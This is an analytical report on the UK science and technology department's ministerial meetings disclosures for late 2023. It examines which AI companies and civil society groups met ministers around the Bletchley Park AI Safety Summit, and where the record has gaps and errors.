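# What UK technology ministers declared for October to December 2023, the quarter of the Bletchley Park AI summit

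## What the return is and how to read it

Every three months, UK government departments publish lists of the outside organisations and people their ministers have met, the gifts and hospitality the ministers accepted, and their official trips abroad. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry responsible for AI policy, published its return for October to December 2023, a set of four files, on 21 March 2024. The meetings file (DSIT, 2024) is the most useful for finding out which AI companies met ministers that autumn. Each row gives only a minister, a date, an organisation and a purpose.

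The quarter is of interest because the UK government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Governments, AI companies, researchers and civil society groups met to discuss the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed a declaration on those risks. At the summit, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, launched the AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests such models.

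### The duty to publish

The duty comes from the Ministerial Code, the rulebook on ministers' conduct. The Institute for Government, a think tank, says David Cameron set up the publication requirements as prime minister and his successors Theresa May and Boris Johnson reinforced them. The institute considers these disclosures the best available evidence of whom senior people in government meet and how they spend their time. The web page for the Cabinet Office's *Ministerial Code* (2010) shows an update on 22 December 2022 and no other until November 2024, so the 2022 version applied throughout this quarter. Paragraph 8.14 of that version covers meetings with external organisations.

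The Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government, gives departments the practical detail in *Ministers’ gifts (given and received), travel, hospitality received and meetings* (2024). Ideally, officials in each minister's private office collect the entries throughout the quarter. Within a month of the quarter's end, the department sends a full draft to the Cabinet Office for an advisory check. The minister, or the senior civil servant who runs the private office, then clears the final version. Ministers remain responsible for the accuracy of their entries, while the permanent secretary, the department's top civil servant, is responsible for the quality of the data and for publishing it on time. The prime minister's office sets the publication slot.

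Data for October to December was due by the end of March, and DSIT published it ten days early. The Cabinet Office published data on its own ministers' meetings the same day (Cabinet Office, 2024). DSIT's previous return, for July to September, was due by the end of December but appeared on 17 January (DSIT, 2024).

The detailed instructions in the Cabinet Office's *How to publish ministerial gifts, hospitality, travel and meetings* apply only to data from January to March 2024 onwards, so DSIT did not compile this return, which covers the previous quarter, under them. A row that falls short of them does not necessarily breach any rule. They are still the clearest account of what a good row should contain, so the return can be judged against them.

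By that standard, a meeting counts if a minister discussed official business with someone from outside government, whether in person, by video or in a formal telephone call. The department names the organisation but not the individual who represented it, except that it should give the names and job titles of senior media figures, including editors and political editors. For a roundtable, a meeting with several organisations, the department should list each one, but may use a collective description if a full list is impracticable. The return normally excludes constituency meetings, meetings with other governments and public bodies, and any meeting whose disclosure would engage an exemption under the Freedom of Information Act.

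A minister with nothing to declare should still have an entry, known as a nil return. The quarter's gifts file, DSIT (2024), contains only nil returns.

### The ministers in the file, and one who is missing

The return lists six ministers. Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, ran the department. Viscount Camrose was the minister for AI, George Freeman was responsible for science and research, and Paul Scully was responsible for technology and the digital economy. In Sunak's reshuffle on 13 November, Andrew Griffith replaced Freeman and Saqib Bhatti replaced Scully. The dates in the file fit this change, as Scully has two rows dated 13 November and Bhatti's first is dated 17 November.

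| Minister | Responsibility | Rows | First and last dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michelle Donelan | Secretary of State | 47 | 9 October to 19 December |
| Viscount Camrose | AI | 38 | 11 October to 14 December |
| Paul Scully | Technology, to 13 November | 25 | 18 October to 13 November |
| George Freeman | Science, to 13 November | 23 | 16 October to 9 November |
| Andrew Griffith | Science, after the reshuffle | 17 | 20 November to 18 December |
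| Saqib Bhatti | Technology, after the reshuffle | 13 | 17 November to 14 December |

The file lists Camrose under his family name, as Jonathan Berry, but DSIT (2024) listed him as Jonathan Camrose in the meetings file for the previous quarter. Searching both files for only one name will miss three months of his meetings.

DSIT's meetings file has no entry for John Whittingdale or Julia Lopez, not even a nil return. Whittingdale was minister of state in both DSIT and the Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) from May to December 2023, according to his government biography, *The Rt Hon Sir John Whittingdale OBE MP*. He was covering for Lopez while she was on maternity leave. She returned to the joint post on 20 December, according to her biography, *Julia Lopez MP*. The culture department's file, DCMS (2024), has 27 rows for Whittingdale and a nil return for Lopez.

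Part of the explanation may be that the departments wanted to avoid entering the same meeting twice. The Cabinet Office guidance tells departments that share a minister to liaise and to divide the entries according to the duties the minister performed for each. On that basis, some of Whittingdale's list would belong to DSIT. He discussed AI policy with Nokia and with Ericsson on 30 October, two days before the summit. On 21 November he met Big Brother Watch, Privacy International, the Ada Lovelace Institute and other groups about the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill. Camrose met the Information Commissioner's Office about the same bill for DSIT less than two weeks later. Several more of Whittingdale's entries concern telecoms.

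Whittingdale is also missing from DSIT's July to September file, which looks more like a standing arrangement than a mistake, though neither file gives a reason. Each department publishes its own file, so anyone who reads only DSIT's will miss at least two meetings that its ministers had about AI.

### What a row counts

The meetings file has 163 rows, 94 of them dated October. The total number of rows for a company or sector is a poor measure of lobbying, because a row can represent very different things.

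On 26 October Donelan gave interviews to Times Radio, Sky Sports, Cosmopolitan, the Mail, the Telegraph and the Financial Times. DSIT entered these as six rows, more than one in eight of her rows for the quarter. On 17 October she had attended a roundtable on frontier AI safety, which DSIT ran jointly with the trade association techUK. It was the largest industry gathering in the file, but DSIT entered it under her name as a single row listing 134 names, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Huawei, Goldman Sachs and several law firms. A count of rows therefore gives the interviews six times the weight of the roundtable.

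Even the 134 names are only a rough count of outside interests. Three are each labelled as a non-executive director of DSIT itself, and three more are a minister and two officials from the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

Some events have more than one row because more than one minister attended. The Life Sciences Council of 21 November appears under both Donelan and Griffith, with the same sixteen organisations each time. A single row can also cover several conversations. Donelan's visit to the United States has one row, dated 13 November, which lists Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon alongside Stanford University and a Texas medical centre, but not how many separate conversations took place. Three rows for Scully on 7 November list Meta, X, Google/YouTube, TikTok and Snap, all on harmful and violent content online. The first also includes Muslim organisations,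 the second includes Jewish organisations, and the third lists only the companies. These could be three meetings or one long session with changing guests.

At least seven other rows involve no private interest, because they record a minister meeting only a regulator or another public body: the communications regulator Ofcom, the Competition and Markets Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office or the housing agency Homes England. Under the later guidance, DSIT could have left out most or all of these.

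Each row in the DSIT file gives the date, the organisation and a few words on the subject. It never gives the length of the meeting, who asked for it or what anyone said. mySociety's *Opening up government ministers' meetings with lobbyists* (2023) describes a partial remedy, a website that pairs each declared meeting with a pre-written Freedom of Information request for the agenda and the list of attendees. The campaign group Transparency International UK (2026) goes further and calls for new legislation so that the public can find out who is lobbying, when, how, about what and why.

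A one-to-one meeting, where the row names only one outside organisation or person, is good evidence that this party had a minister's attention on that day. It is a much stronger sign of access than being one name among 134, so the two should not be counted in the same total.

### Errors and blank cells

The file also contains mistakes. It dates Freeman's meeting with Homes England 2 November 2013. The year must be 2023, since DSIT did not exist in 2013, but filtering the spreadsheet for the right quarter would drop the row. Freeman also has two rows for 30 October that list the same ten organisations, with the same misspelling of the drug discovery company BenevolentAI. One row gives the purpose as a roundtable on regulatory test beds and skills, and the other as AI in life sciences. Someone almost certainly entered one roundtable twice, which would bring the true total down to 162.

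The return names organisations inconsistently, so a simple search is unreliable. The German AI developer Aleph Alpha appears as "Aleph Aplha". Google's businesses appear under several names, including "Deepmind", "Google / Google Deepmind" and "Google/YouTube". "X" usually means the social network, but in one of Camrose's rows it means X, The Moonshot Factory, a Google research laboratory.

The return appears to have at least one gap at the start of the quarter. Its earliest row is for 9 October, but the return for DSIT's special advisers, the political appointees who assist ministers, shows an adviser joining Donelan, the Secretary of State, for press meetings at the Conservative Party conference a week earlier. That file, DSIT (2024), lists The Times on 2 October and the Financial Times and the Evening Standard on 3 October. Donelan's own rows include none of these meetings. Meetings at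 party conferences usually count as political and are left out of the returns, but under the later guidance they are included if a senior media figure is present.

On 5 December 2023, DSIT (2023) amended the travel costs for three trips by Scully and Freeman in the April to June return, citing an administrative error. But the 2013 date is still on the October to December meetings page, which gives its latest update as 21 March 2024.

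The most serious fault is that four rows name no organisation in the GOV.UK preview, the table that the website displays alongside the downloadable CSV file. In each row, the purpose appears in the organisation column and the last column is empty. Donelan has two of these rows, one on 18 October, "To discuss DSIT business", and one on 18 December about the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill, which gave the competition regulator new powers over the largest technology companies. Scully's row, on 30 October, and Bhatti's, on 13 December, concern the same bill, and Bhatti's also lists the "general tech landscape".

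These cells may be filled in the CSV file, though this is unconfirmed. The same kind of gap occurs in the preview of DSIT's previous return, in a Camrose row for 27 September, and in the culture department's file, in a row for the culture secretary, Lucy Frazer, on 30 November. It also occurs in DSIT (2025), the meetings file for July to September 2024, under a different government. Officials in two departments are unlikely to have kept making the same mistake by chance. The departments may have entered the names correctly, and the names may then have been lost from the web preview or from copies of it.

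Until a check of the CSV file settles the matter, the four rows are evidence of meetings with unknown parties, three of them about a bill in which the largest technology companies had a direct stake. Because those parties are unknown, a company with no one-to-one row in the preview may still have had a one-to-one meeting.

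## Meetings with AI companies before the summit, 9 to 31 October 2023

Before the summit, Michelle Donelan met a handful of well-known model developers one at a time. Camrose, the minister for AI, met a more varied group of 20 firms in eleven days. Both DSIT ministers also attended large roundtables with academics and industry.

### Donelan's meetings

On 9 October Donelan met DeepMind, Google's AI research company, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. DSIT gives the AI Safety Summit as the purpose of both meetings. On 18 October she discussed the summit with Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, and with Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models. She also met Amazon that day "to discuss DSIT business". On 23 October she met Inflection, the American start-up behind the chatbot Pi, "to discuss AI".

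On 17 October she also met Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning Canadian computer scientist, with the purpose again given as "to discuss AI". Just over two weeks later, the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) announced that DSIT had commissioned Bengio to lead a report on the state of the science. The meeting may have been about that role, but the stated purpose is too vague to confirm it.

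Donelan held two AI roundtables on 25 October. One was with think tanks, and its row lists eleven entries, including the Tony Blair Institute, Policy Exchange, the Adam Smith Institute and two programmes at Chatham House. The other was with eight investment firms, including General Catalyst and Radical Ventures. That row also lists Matt Clifford as if he were an outside party. Clifford ran an investment company, but he was also one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, so he was probably there at least partly for the government.

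Some of Donelan's other rows may not record meetings in the ordinary sense. One row for 30 October names the AI Fringe, a week of public events that ran alongside the summit. According to Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest*, a newsletter from a group that campaigns for a public say over data and AI, Donelan opened the Fringe with a speech. Under the later Cabinet Office guidance, a speech counts as a meeting only if the minister took away views from the audience, for instance through a substantial question session. Another row for that day lists the organisation as "DSIT SoS & AI Safety Summit Roundtable Chairs". "SoS" means Secretary of State, so the row identifies only Donelan herself.

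### Camrose's meetings

Camrose declared 27 meetings between 12 and 30 October with the purpose "To discuss the AI Safety Summit." Twenty were one-to-one meetings with companies, four were with other organisations or individuals, and three were roundtables.

The company meetings came in batches, which would fit short back-to-back calls. On 20 October he met Salesforce, the AI chip maker Cerebras, the defence software firm Adarga, and the model developers xAI and Aleph Alpha. He met LabGenius, a drug discovery company, on the 23rd. On the 24th he met five companies, including Adept, an American start-up building AI that operates software. On the 25th he met Quantexa, Palantir, the German defence company Helsing and the French model developer Mistral. He met Sony and three smaller firms on the 26th, and Bosch on the 30th.

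Seven of the 20 firms had already attended an event with a DSIT minister less than two weeks before their individual meetings with Camrose. Adarga, Mind Foundry, Palantir, Quantexa and Bosch were at the techUK roundtable on 17 October. Best Practice AI was at a British Academy roundtable on 12 October, and Unlikely AI was at an event with Paul Scully, the technology minister, on 18 October.

He also declared four one-to-one meetings in October "to discuss Artificial Intelligence", with no mention of the summit. He met Samsung on the 18th. On the 11th he met the chip maker Nvidia, Google's research laboratory X (The Moonshot Factory) and the events company Inspired Minds!, probably during his trip to Amsterdam and Geneva.

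### The official pre-summit events

The government planned four official events for people who would not be at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) gives their dates and themes in its introduction to the summit, and the chair's statement names the same four hosts. All four events match rows in the meetings file.

| Date | Host | Official theme | DSIT minister | Participants listed |
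|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 October | Alan Turing Institute | UK strengths in AI safety, international collaboration | Donelan | Host only |
| 12 October | British Academy | AI for the public good | Camrose | 29 names |
| 17 October | techUK | Opportunities, risks and the tech sector's solutions | Donelan and Camrose | 134 names in Donelan's row, 16 in Camrose's |
| 25 October | Royal Society | AI safety risks across scientific disciplines | Donelan and Camrose | Host only, or "academics" |

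Donelan and Camrose both declared the techUK roundtable, the largest industry meeting of the quarter. Camrose's row has only 16 names, including Huawei, Siemens, Anduril and Amazon, and all 16 are also in Donelan's longer list. The most likely explanation is that the guests split into groups and Camrose's row covers only his own. His row alone makes the meeting look smaller than it was. The full guest list included five of the seven companies that published safety policies for the summit (all but Anthropic and Inflection), along with banks, consultancies and law firms that mostly use AI or advise on it.

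Neither minister's row for the Royal Society event names a participant. Donelan's calls it an "AI workshop" and Camrose's mentions only "academics across scientific disciplines". One panellist was Neff, whose *AI Safety Summit Diary* (2023) includes a photograph of her with her fellow panellists at the Royal Society that day.

There were more events than these four. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) counts 24 in its summary of pre-summit engagement, with ministers from DSIT and other departments at most of them. It also names the Founders Forum (a network of entrepreneurs) and the British Standards Institution (BSI) as partners. Scully declared a meeting on 18 October to discuss "AI policy" with the Founders Forum and a couple of dozen start-ups and investors, including Stability AI and Synthesia. He declared another on the same subject on 26 October with 28 organisations, including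 Mastercard and the supermarket chain Morrisons. That entry does not mention BSI, but BSI's *Minister calls for more collaboration to accelerate AI adoption* describes an event with Scully on the same day, probably the same one.

With the think tank and investor roundtables included, eight events have a plausible match in DSIT's file, or nine if George Freeman's roundtable on AI in life sciences was part of the programme. If ministers attended more than half of the 24 events, they attended at least 13. Probably either other departments' ministers attended the remaining four or more, or DSIT did not count them as meetings.

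### The guest list

Meeting a minister seems to have been only loosely connected to attending the summit. The official list of attendees, also part of the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes all six of the technology companies that Donelan saw alone in October, counting Amazon Web Services as Amazon. It includes only eight of the 20 that Camrose met: Salesforce, xAI, Aleph Alpha, Adept, Helsing, Mistral, Palantir and Sony.

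Those eight are all foreign companies, while most of the 12 that are missing are British. Camrose may have been preparing some of the foreign guests and also hearing from domestic firms for which there was no room. This is a guess based on the names, but it fits the government's stated plan to keep the summit to around 100 participants and gather views from everyone else beforehand.

UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 40 industry and related organisations on the summit's attendee list, half of them with headquarters in the United States. Sixteen of the 40 had a declared one-to-one meeting with Donelan or Camrose in October, or 17 if the meeting with X, The Moonshot Factory counts as one with Google. Twelve, including Alibaba, Tencent, Databricks, Conjecture and Anthropic, appear nowhere in DSIT's file for the quarter, so a company did not need a declared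 meeting with a DSIT minister that quarter to attend.

### The seven companies with safety policies

Anthropic's absence is the most surprising, because it was a leading developer of frontier AI and one of seven companies that published safety policies for the summit, setting out how they handled the risks of their models. The UK government's press release of 27 October, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, lists six of the seven, and the chair's statement adds Inflection.

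The table below shows every row that names one of the seven in October, and in DSIT's return for the previous quarter.

| Company | One-to-one, October | In a group, October | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Donelan, 18 October, "DSIT business" | techUK roundtable | None |
| Anthropic | None | None | Donelan, 29 August, AI |
| Google DeepMind | Donelan, 9 October, the summit | techUK roundtable | Donelan, 24 August, AI; biosecurity council, 14 September |
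| Inflection | Donelan, 23 October, AI | None | None |
| Meta | None | techUK roundtable; social media roundtable, 11 October | Donelan, 13 September, online safety and competition; child safety roundtable, 4 September |
| Microsoft | None | techUK roundtable | Child safety roundtable, 4 September |
| OpenAI | Donelan, 9 October, the summit | techUK roundtable | None |

In the October entries, four of the seven companies had one-to-one meetings with a minister, Meta and Microsoft had only shared meetings, and Anthropic had none. Anthropic's absence does not show that it was out of favour or keeping its distance, because DSIT's previous return lists a meeting between Donelan and Anthropic alone on 29 August, to discuss AI. She had met DeepMind for the same purpose five days earlier, and she met Meta alone in September. From July to October, every company of the seven except Microsoft had a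 one-to-one meeting.

"DSIT business" in Amazon's row might mean the summit, but it could as easily mean online safety or the digital markets bill, which Donelan discussed with Amazon in December. Only three of the seven companies have a one-to-one meeting listed in October that certainly concerned AI.

The two returns together cannot show that a company had no contact with the government. The name missing from Donelan's blank row for 18 October could be any of the three companies without a one-to-one row, or someone with no interest in AI. The returns also cover only ministers, and other people did much of the preparation. According to the introduction to the summit, Clifford and Jonathan Black, the prime minister's other representative, began discussions with several leading frontier AI organisations. Ministers in other departments met technology companies too. The Cabinet Office return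 lists a meeting between Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, and Apple on 2 October.

There is also direct evidence of contact that the October rows do not record. In a written statement of 9 November, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (UK Parliament, 2023), Scully said that the government had used the weeks before the summit to "work with and encourage" leading frontier AI organisations to publish their policies. Anthropic published one, and somebody in government very probably dealt with the company about it, but no DSIT minister has a row recording that contact.

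### The complaint from civil society

On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Rishi Sunak calling the summit a missed opportunity. Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, coordinated the letter. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists Amnesty International, Liberty, Mozilla and several international union federations among the signatories.

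The letter's signatories wrote that the summit had "marginalised" the communities and workers most affected by AI, and that the involvement of civil society had been "selective and limited". They also thought the agenda gave too much weight to remote existential risks from systems built by the same companies that wanted to shape the rules. They wanted attention to harms that people already suffered, such as dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling for loans and discredited predictive policing.

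The government does not seem to have replied to the letter directly. The closest it came was its summary of pre-summit engagement, published the next day. The summary does not mention the letter, but it describes the 24 events as part of "an ambitious and truly inclusive public dialogue" and says that hundreds of individuals, businesses and organisations took part. In his statement of 9 November, Scully also said the discussions had allowed a range of voices to be heard in shaping the key policy decisions. The government had already set out its position on the agenda in the introduction to the summit, which said that bias, misinformation and mass automation mattered but were best dealt with through existing international and domestic processes.

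The meetings file supports parts of both accounts. Ministers did hear from civil society. The British Academy roundtable on 12 October included Citizens Advice, the Institute for the Future of Work and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. The TUC itself had attended a roundtable with Donelan on 29 August, along with seven other organisations. Camrose met UKBlackTech, which promotes diversity in the technology sector, on 26 October. On 30 October he met the consumer organisation Which?, the legal researcher Natalie Byrom and Connected by Data.

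Connected by Data met the minister for AI on the same day it released a letter about being excluded. The file does not show whether the meeting or the letter came first, or who asked for the meeting. The group's newsletter covers its summit activities at length but does not mention the meeting.

But the timing supports the signatories. The government had published the summit's objectives on 4 September, and the meetings with Which?, Byrom and Connected by Data took place two days before the summit opened. Those meetings could hardly have informed the agenda, though they could have informed later policy. None of the three organisations that Camrose saw alone, Which?, Connected by Data and UKBlackTech, is on the official list of attendees. He had seen at least 15 companies by the time he met the first of the three, UKBlackTech.

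Donelan had no one-to-one meetings with campaign groups, charities or unions in October, and no union or consumer body attended her think tank roundtable. On 29 August, Anthropic had its own meeting, while the TUC shared one with seven others.

The summit's guest list partly weakens the signatories' case. It has 46 entries under academia and civil society and 40 under industry, so "dominated by Big Tech" is hard to defend by counting entries. Two of the 46, the AI Now Institute and the Mozilla Foundation, are organisations that Cantwell-Corn lists among the letter's supporters. But many of the 46 are universities and research institutes, and none is a trade union, so the TUC's own complaint stands.

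### How little the purposes reveal

Under the later Cabinet Office guidance, departments should give a meaningful description of each meeting, including the key topics and any specific policy or legislation affected. They should not use broad phrases such as "general discussion" or "introductory meeting". The guidance's model entry, about a visit to the National Space Centre, mentions the National Space Strategy and UK investment in the space sector.

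Few of the October rows on AI make clear what was discussed. The only purpose given in 34 of that month's 94 rows, 27 of them Camrose's and seven Donelan's, is the AI Safety Summit. That identifies an event, but a company might have wanted to discuss an invitation, the contents of its safety policy, the treatment of open-source models, or whether the government should test models before release. Asking for an invitation is a matter of logistics, but arguing against testing would be lobbying on one of the main questions before the summit.

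"To discuss AI" is even vaguer, and "DSIT business" could mean anything the department deals with. Other entries show that ministers could have been more specific. On 23 October, the day he saw LabGenius about the summit, Camrose met water companies "to discuss the National Underground Asset Register", which is the kind of detail the guidance asks for. Donelan's September entry for Meta mentions online safety and digital competition.

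The government's summary of pre-summit engagement describes some of the views expressed at the roundtables, without attributing them to anyone. Some participants, for example, feared that complex regulation would favour the technology giants over smaller firms, and others saw open-source AI as a possible advantage for the UK. The government published no summary of the one-to-one meetings, where a company had the best chance to press its own case.

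Reporters could not have examined the meetings at the time, because DSIT did not publish its records of them until more than four months after the summit. Coverage in the last days of October, such as Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*, concentrated on the letter and the guest list. There appears to have been no press or academic analysis of the October meetings since.

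## The two days of the summit, which the DSIT return leaves out

Donelan was the summit's host minister, but DSIT's meetings file has no row for her on either day. She discussed the summit with Imperial College London on 31 October, and her next listed meeting was with the satellite operator Eutelsat on 9 November. Camrose's rows stop on 30 October and resume on 13 November with a conference on the creative industries.

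DSIT lists five meetings for 1 and 2 November, including the one it misdated to 2013, and none concerns AI. Freeman met the drug company AbbVie and the Engineering Biology Leadership Council on the 1st, and Homes England on the 2nd. Scully met five regional technology groups on the 1st and the investment firm Inventive Capital Partners on the 2nd.

No row for the quarter mentions the AI Safety Institute either. This absence is easier to explain, because the institute was part of DSIT and ministers do not declare meetings with their own officials.

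### Where the summit meetings appear

Other government returns do list meetings on those two days. The Cabinet Office return has six rows for Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister. The prime minister's own list, *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, October to December 2023* (2024), has one. The file for DSIT's most senior officials (DSIT, 2024) has one for Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser.

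| Date | Minister or official | Outside party | Purpose given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November | Dowden | Stability AI, Cohere and Scale, in three separate rows | AI policy and the UK investment landscape |
| 2 November | Dowden | Meta and Microsoft, in two separate rows | AI policy and the UK investment landscape |
| 2 November | Dowden | Roundtable of 15 organisations | Risks and opportunities of AI |
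| 2 November | Sunak | Tesla, SpaceX and X Corp | Development of AI, AI safety and regulation, the technology ecosystem |
| 2 November | McLean | Scale AI | "AI discussion" |

Dowden's roundtable brought together Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The other six participants were the venture capital firm Greylock Partners, the Université de Montréal, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the philanthropy Schmidt Futures, the Institute for Advanced Study and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. Bengio works at the Université de Montréal, so he probably attended, but the row names only the institution.

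These rows show more access to ministers than DSIT's October entries do. All seven companies that published safety policies for the summit were at the roundtable, including Anthropic, which has no row in DSIT's file. Meta and Microsoft, whose October meetings with DSIT ministers were all shared, each had a one-to-one meeting with Dowden on 2 November. With his meetings included, all seven companies had a one-to-one meeting with a minister between July and the end of the summit.

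All five of Dowden's one-to-one meetings were with companies, and all had the same stated purpose, which covered both AI policy and investment. A company deciding whether to invest in the UK has some leverage when it talks to a minister about regulation, but the entries do not show whether anyone used it.

Scale, an American company that prepares data for training and testing AI models, is the only organisation listed as having one-to-one meetings on both days, first with Dowden and then with McLean. It had attended the techUK roundtable in October but is not listed as meeting any DSIT minister one-to-one that quarter.

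Sunak's row names Tesla, SpaceX and X Corp, all Elon Musk's companies. Musk attended the summit and appeared with Sunak at a public event in London on the evening of 2 November. The row could refer to that event, a private conversation around it, or both. It omits xAI, Musk's AI developer and the company on the summit's guest list, so a search for xAI finds Camrose's meeting of 20 October but not Sunak's row. None of the seven companies with safety policies appears in Sunak's list for the quarter.

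The Home Office (2024) return lists an official side event on 30 October about AI and child sexual abuse, but no AI meeting on the summit days. Suella Braverman, then the home secretary, and Chris Philp, the policing minister, both declared the event. The participants included the National Crime Agency, the Internet Watch Foundation and Stability AI, which makes image generators. Stability AI therefore had contact with three ministers outside DSIT in three days. Philp also declared AI roundtables on 16 and 30 October, without naming any participants.

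The closest match in the culture department's (DCMS) return is a roundtable on AI and culture that Lord Parkinson, the arts minister, held with the group What Next? on 1 November. DCMS lists no meeting with an AI company on either day. The Foreign Office return, FCDO (2024), lists nothing about the summit and no meeting with an AI company on those dates. However, four of its rows are dated November or December 2024, months after the file came out, so its dates need the same caution as DSIT's. It is unconfirmed whether ministers at the Department for Business and Trade declared any summit meetings.

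### The rule on conferences

DSIT may have left out the two days because it did not regard attending the summit as a meeting. The later Cabinet Office guidance applies the same test to conferences, seminars and receptions as to speeches. Departments decide case by case, and attendance counts as a meeting only if the minister "took away views and discussion points from attendees" on government business through active engagement, such as an in-depth discussion.

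The guidance did not yet apply to this return, but it can show whether the omission would be reasonable by the standard the government later set.

A speech to open the summit would fall outside the rule. Leaving out the first day's roundtables is harder to justify. They brought governments, companies, academics and civil society groups together to discuss the risks of frontier AI and what to do about them, and the government published summaries of what participants said. If a minister took part in one, that would very likely count as active engagement. DSIT's return omits the roundtables, though it includes Donelan's meeting on 30 October to prepare for them with the "AI Safety Summit Roundtable Chairs".

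The second day's absence is easier to explain, at least for Donelan. Under the published programme, Sunak was to convene a small group of governments, companies and experts while Donelan met her counterparts from other countries. The return normally leaves out meetings with other governments unless an outside organisation also attends.

DSIT's practice that autumn also counts against the conference explanation. Its file includes Donelan at Bloomberg's Global Tech Summit on 24 October and at the AI Fringe on 30 October, and Camrose at the Creative Industries Conference on 13 November. The closest comparison is the Global Investment Summit on 27 November, which the government also hosted. DSIT entered a row for Andrew Griffith, the new science minister, naming 15 companies whose representatives he had met there, including IBM, BlackRock and the chip designer Graphcore. It could have made a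 similar entry for the AI summit.

Dowden's entry would not have excused DSIT from making its own. Under the later guidance, when ministers from two departments attend the same meeting, their offices should agree on the purpose and the list of guests, which only makes sense if both departments declare the meeting. Neither department has to name the other's minister, so Dowden's entry does not show whether Donelan or Camrose attended.

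Exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, such as those for national security, policy-making and commercial interests, could plausibly apply to discussions of dangerous AI capabilities. But under the guidance, departments should consider whether a careful description would allow disclosure, particularly where a public record already exists. The government had published the summit's guest list.

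The most likely explanation is that DSIT treated everything on the official programme as attendance at a conference, and that its ministers either held no separate meetings with companies or did not record them. Sunak's list fits this, since it omits his session with governments and companies on 2 November and includes only Musk's firms. Dowden's one-to-one meetings also fit if his office arranged them alongside the summit. His roundtable could have been another separate meeting or part of the programme, in which case the Cabinet Office disclosed more than DSIT about the same event.

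The Cabinet Office's *Ministers' overseas travel and meetings* (2025) repeats the rule almost word for word, so the returns for a future summit could have the same gap.

### What the companies agreed to on 2 November

The missing sessions matter because in one of them the government and the companies reached an understanding about safety testing. A chair's statement published that day set out a plan for governments and developers to work together on testing new frontier models before and after release. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, and the governments agreed to build up their own capacity for testing and safety research.

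Ten companies took part: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. The participating governments were the UK, the United States, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, together with the European Union. China had agreed the summit's declaration the day before but was not among them.

Nine of the ten companies, all but xAI, also appear in Dowden's roundtable row. The overlap suggests that his roundtable was either part of the same session or a discussion with the same guests on the same day. If it was part of the session, the closest any minister's return comes to declaring the testing talks is that row in the Cabinet Office file, which does not mention testing.

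The understanding was voluntary and created no legal duty. It left each company and the testers to settle how early the testers would get access to a model and how much of it they could examine.

In the UK, testing was the job of the AI Safety Institute, which Sunak had announced in a speech on 26 October. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had set up earlier in 2023. The technology investor Ian Hogarth led the taskforce and went on to chair the institute. As well as testing models, the institute was to research safety and share what it learned with other governments.

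In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and directed it towards risks such as cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime. The new name can mislead people searching the records into thinking it is a different body. Searching ministers' returns for either name would find few of its dealings with companies, because officials arrange and run the tests.

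### Which officials have to declare meetings

In 2023 very few officials had to publish their meetings. DSIT's file for October to December has 14 rows and covers only Sarah Munby, the department's permanent secretary, and McLean, who has the same rank.

Three of these rows concern AI, including McLean's meeting with Scale AI. Munby met the drug company GSK on 10 October to discuss AI, AI regulation "(including the AI Safety Summit)" and a review of clinical trials. Munby also met the University of Bristol on 13 October to discuss buying the Isambard-AI supercomputer. The GSK row is more informative than any of Donelan's or Camrose's rows about the summit because it lists regulation as a subject.

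The culture department, DCMS, followed the same practice and headed the column of names in its officials' file for the quarter "Permanent Secretary Only". The people who did most of the detailed work on the summit, in any department, could therefore meet AI companies without the meetings appearing in these files.

The rules are now wider. The Cabinet Office's *Senior Officials' business expenses, hospitality received and meetings with external organisations* (2024) requires departments to publish the meetings of:

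- permanent secretaries
- directors general, the rank below
- finance directors and commercial directors
- directors in charge of a project in the government's major projects portfolio.

Most other directors still fall outside the rule. One sentence in the guidance seems to require every official of director rank or above to declare meetings, but the next paragraph and the annex on meetings both give the shorter list of posts. If the shorter list applies, a director who works on AI regulation has to declare hospitality from a company but not a meeting with it. AI Security Institute staff who negotiate access to a model would have to declare their meetings only if they held one of the listed posts.

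The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethical standards, had wanted the returns to go further and include all directors and special advisers. In its tracker of the government's response, *Transparency around Lobbying, responses to recommendations by CSPL and PACAC* (2024), the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption counts the recommendation on senior civil servants as fully met, which is generous given how many directors the rule omits. The previous government refused to extend the duty to special advisers, arguing that they cannot authorise spending or exercise statutory powers. But a company might well lobby an adviser who lacks those powers, because the adviser can influence the minister.

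Even so, the wider rule has made a visible difference. UKTN's *DSIT officials met with Google, Anthropic to discuss AI in public services* reported in March 2025 that senior DSIT officials had met Google at least eight times in the last quarter of 2024, more often than they met any other company. Officials also met Anthropic that December to discuss AI agents and their potential in public services. One official's trip abroad to meet Google for a dinner and a "strategic dialogue" cost more than £6,000.

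DSIT's file of officials' meetings for the last quarter of 2023 listed none with Google or Anthropic. The difference is almost no evidence that contact increased, because this earlier file covered only two people. Officials may have met Google just as often in the weeks around the summit.

### The proposal for a single database

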